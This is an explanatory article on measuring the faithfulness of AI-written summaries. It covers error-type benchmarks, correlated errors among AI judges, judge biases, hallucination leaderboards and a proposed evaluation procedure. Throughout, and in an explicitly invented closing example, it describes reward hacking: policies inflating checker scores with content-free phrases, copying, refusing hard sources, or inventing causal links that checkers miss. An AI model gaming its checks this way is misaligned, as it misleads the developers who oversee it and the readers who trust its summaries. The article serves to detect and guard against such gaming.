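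Zhang and colleagues add that a checker can top a ranking by accepting otherwise good summaries that contain one bad sentence, as annotators do. High agreement with their labels therefore doesn't mean that a checker is strict.

### Which errors do they miss?

An average also hides large differences between kinds of error. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) had LLMs insert known errors into accurate texts, checked the results by hand, and then asked other models to name the type of error, if any. The examples below apply the paper's categories to the Harwick item.

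| Type | Example | GPT-5 | o3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | The council will borrow the rest. | 63.5% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| Wrong entity | The council will pay £150,000. | 57.1% | 61.9% | 76.2% |
| Wrong circumstance | The library will close on 3 May. | 62.1% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| Wrong reference | The mobile library should reopen in September. | 42.2% | 43.8% | 9.4% |
| Wrong link | The library will close because rainwater ruined 400 books. | 16.7% | 0.0% | 26.7% |
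| Outside information | The library will gain a café. | 60.5% | 81.6% | 86.8% |
| No error | | 41.3% | 80.2% | 81.0% |

Naming the wrong error type counts as a miss, so the models may have noticed more errors than these figures show. The results for wrong links also appear to come from only about 30 examples. Still, all three models handled these errors poorly. Both halves of the example in the table are true, and only the word "because" is wrong. GPT-5 also found fault with more than half of the accurate texts.

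Bai and colleagues also trained two checkers on errors inserted in the same way. The better one scored 92.3% on their benchmark, almost 28 points ahead of the best general model. On FRANK, an older set of real summaries with human labels, it scored 77.2%, against 77.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 given one example. FRANK's scoring was simpler, so scores on the two test sets are not directly comparable, but the checker's lead had disappeared. A checker can look excellent when its test errors were made the same way as its training errors.

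Wording can also affect a metric's score. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) measures how much scores change when a summary is rewritten without changing its meaning. MiniCheck, a small support checker, and UniEval were the most stable of the metrics it covers. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) looked for phrases that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries, and chose "the document discusses" to try to inflate scores. The phrase contains no facts, but a policy might raise its score by learning to write it.

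### Does a second checker solve the problem?

A checker that wasn't used in training won't share all the quirks of the one that was, but it may share many of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine LLMs from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither, a task close to a support checker's. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

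To estimate how many independent opinions the panel provides, Kohli used

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent judges would all have failed on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong 9.1% of the time.

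Choosing judges from different model families made little difference. Errors had an average correlation of 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them. By the same formula, two judges from different families count as 1.44 independent opinions, compared with 1.39 for two from the same family. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

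Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of these apparent errors are debatable. But even on the 179 pairs with at least 80% human agreement, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

Other studies support this. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, models from the same family agreed about as often as models from different families. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLMs and decision models, which return probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, so using stronger judges may not make the checks more independent.

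Some evidence supports the other side. Hobbs and Hinson cite a test on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims in which a decision model and a leading LLM were equally accurate but made different errors. In their own test, when two checkers both marked a claim as supported with high confidence, they were right 98.7% of the time. That percentage depends on how many of the claims were actually supported, and nobody had trained a model to exploit those checkers.

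Combining checkers has had mixed results. Hobbs and Hinson's system scored about two points higher than each of the two checkers that read every claim, but its lead over the third checker could have been due to chance. On FaithBench, a set of summaries on which earlier detectors often disagreed, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 84.0% for o3-mini-high alone. A majority vote of three other models scored 80.7%, or 80.2% with an o3 model added.

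### What else sways an AI judge?

AI judges often compare whole summaries, so preferences unrelated to whether the source supports the summary can influence their judgments. One of these is a preference for length, as the success of Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward suggests.

*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) collected more than 94,000 judgements comparing human-written and machine summaries. The less wording a machine summary shared with the human one, the more the judges favoured it, even when a small model had written it. A policy that drifts from human wording during training could therefore win more comparisons without improving. When the two summaries were similar, the judges were more likely to be swayed by which came first, so each pair should be judged in both orders.

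*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) seems to contradict this, since its five AI judges consistently preferred human summaries for informativeness and faithfulness. But they scored each quality separately, and the researchers excluded every model's verdicts on its own summaries. Separate scoring may explain the difference, though the two studies also used different texts and models.

Language models used as judges can favour their own output, but the bias varies between models. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which tests responses based on long documents, judges scored their own model's output 3.23% higher on average. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 underrated its own.

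*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judge models overestimate the accuracy of weaker models because they accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. In a summary, the shared mistake could be a plausible inference that the source doesn't support. The paper recommends calibrating the judge against correct labels for each model it evaluates.

The choice of prompt can matter as much as the choice of judge. *PRIMEAPE* tested three prompts on 35 combinations of language and quality, and the same judge came first under all three prompts in only four of those combinations.

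### What do hallucination leaderboards measure?

Vectara, which sells a hallucination detector, runs a well-known leaderboard for summaries. Models summarise more than 7,700 articles, and the company's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

Some older models had lower hallucination rates than the newest ones. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on 22 October 2026. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

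The detector gives one verdict per summary, which puts longer summaries at a disadvantage, so these figures don't show that the newer models are worse summarisers.

Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate. It publishes the share of articles each model summarised, along with average length, and in its announcement it ranked only models that summarised at least 95% of the articles. This threshold stops a model from reaching the top by refusing every difficult text, but none of these figures measures whether a summary contains the important facts.

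The instructions also limit summaries to 20% of the source's length. A summary of the 79-word Harwick item can therefore have at most 15 words, which is enough for the thin summary but far too few for the balanced one. The limit is less severe for most articles on the leaderboard because they are much longer.

A second Vectara leaderboard uses FaithJudge, an LLM judge whose prompt includes human-annotated examples of hallucination. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.9% for GPT-4.1, the reverse of their order on the main leaderboard. The two leaderboards use different articles as well as different judges, so it is unclear which difference matters more.

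FACTS Grounding is stricter about refusals. Its judges first decide whether a response answers the request, and they count it as inaccurate if it doesn't. In the first version, this lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved one model from first place to second. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) keeps the rule in the second version, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. The rule catches refusals and very poor answers, but a summary that covers little could still count as an answer.

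### A test procedure

A developer needs several measures at once to tell whether training improved a summariser, because a policy can usually do well on any single measure without writing better summaries. The procedure below combines precautions from the studies above, but no study has tested it as a whole.

Before training, the developer holds some sources out of the training data and has people list the key facts in each. The developer also chooses a second checker, preferably of a different kind and from another model family, and finalises its instructions. This checker will share some errors with the one used in training, so agreement between them is only weak evidence of improvement, but a large disagreement is a useful warning.

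The same report should then cover the untrained model, several points during training and the final model:

- the share of sentences each checker accepts
- key-fact coverage
- average length
- the share of words in long exact matches with the source
- the share of vacuous sentences
- the share of refusals

Checks for copying, refusals and vacuous sentences belong together because Pham and colleagues found policies that did each. Their test for vacuous sentences needs a question, but a summariser's developer could instead check whether a few unrelated articles also support each sentence. "The article discusses recent events" would be true of many of them. Refusals should count as zero coverage, because otherwise a model could raise its average by refusing the hardest sources.

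If summary length has changed, the developer should also compare summaries of similar length, such as pairs from the same source whose word counts differ by less than 10%. This leaves out sources for which only one model wrote a long summary, so the developer should report how many pairs remain. Asking both models for the same number of sentences avoids that problem, but tests them under an instruction that users may not give.

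Next, people check a sample of summary sentences against the source. Annotators should not know which model wrote a sentence or what the checkers decided. They should check each claim separately, because Zhang and colleagues found that people sometimes accept a sentence that contains one unsupported claim. The sample must include sentences that both checkers accepted, since that is where their shared mistakes are.

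With one random sentence from each of 300 sources, an estimate near 85% has a margin of error of about four points. The difference between two such estimates has a margin of nearly six points, so a sample of this size can detect a large decline but not a small one. The developer can also use the labels to measure how many supported and unsupported sentences each checker accepts. The developer should measure these rates again at every point, because training can change them.

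Finally, someone should read whole summaries from each point in training. A habit that appears in one summary in ten has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 random summaries. Reading can catch a stock phrase that nobody thought to measure, such as the "attempted compromise" in the Reddit summaries.

### A higher score from a worse model

Suppose a developer trains a news summariser to raise key-fact coverage and the share of sentences that a support checker accepts. These results are invented:

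| Measure | Before | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, training checker | 88% | 90% | 94% |
| Supported, second checker | 87% | 89% | 90% |
| Key facts covered | 61% | 64% | 65% |
| Words per summary | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Words in exact matches | 31% | 30% | 29% |
| Vacuous sentences | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Refusals | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Supported, annotators (300 sentences) | 88% | 89% | 80% |

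The final model scores best of the three on the automatic measures. Its summaries cover more, copy slightly less and have not become shorter or vaguer. Support has also improved according to the second checker. Comparing summaries of similar length would give the same result, because average length has barely changed.

The problem is visible only in the last row. Annotators found 36 unsupported sentences out of 300 before training and 60 at the end, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The training checker accepted 12 of the 36 but 48 of the 60. The checker's score rose because the model's errors had become harder for it to detect.

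Reading the summaries shows that, by the end of training, the model often joins two true facts with an invented cause, as in "Rainwater ruined about 400 books, so the library will close on 3 March." The key-fact matcher credits both facts. Both checkers tend to accept the sentence because, like the LLMs in Bai and colleagues' test, they are poor at judging links between events.

Scores rose by six points on the training checker but only three on the second checker. This gap is weak evidence of reward hacking, because a real improvement could also produce it if the second checker were less sensitive.

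The developer should keep the halfway model, which covers more than the original and is about as faithful. To train further, the developer could add examples of false links to the checker's training data. The developer would then need a new sample of human labels, because the next policy might make a different kind of error that both checkers miss.
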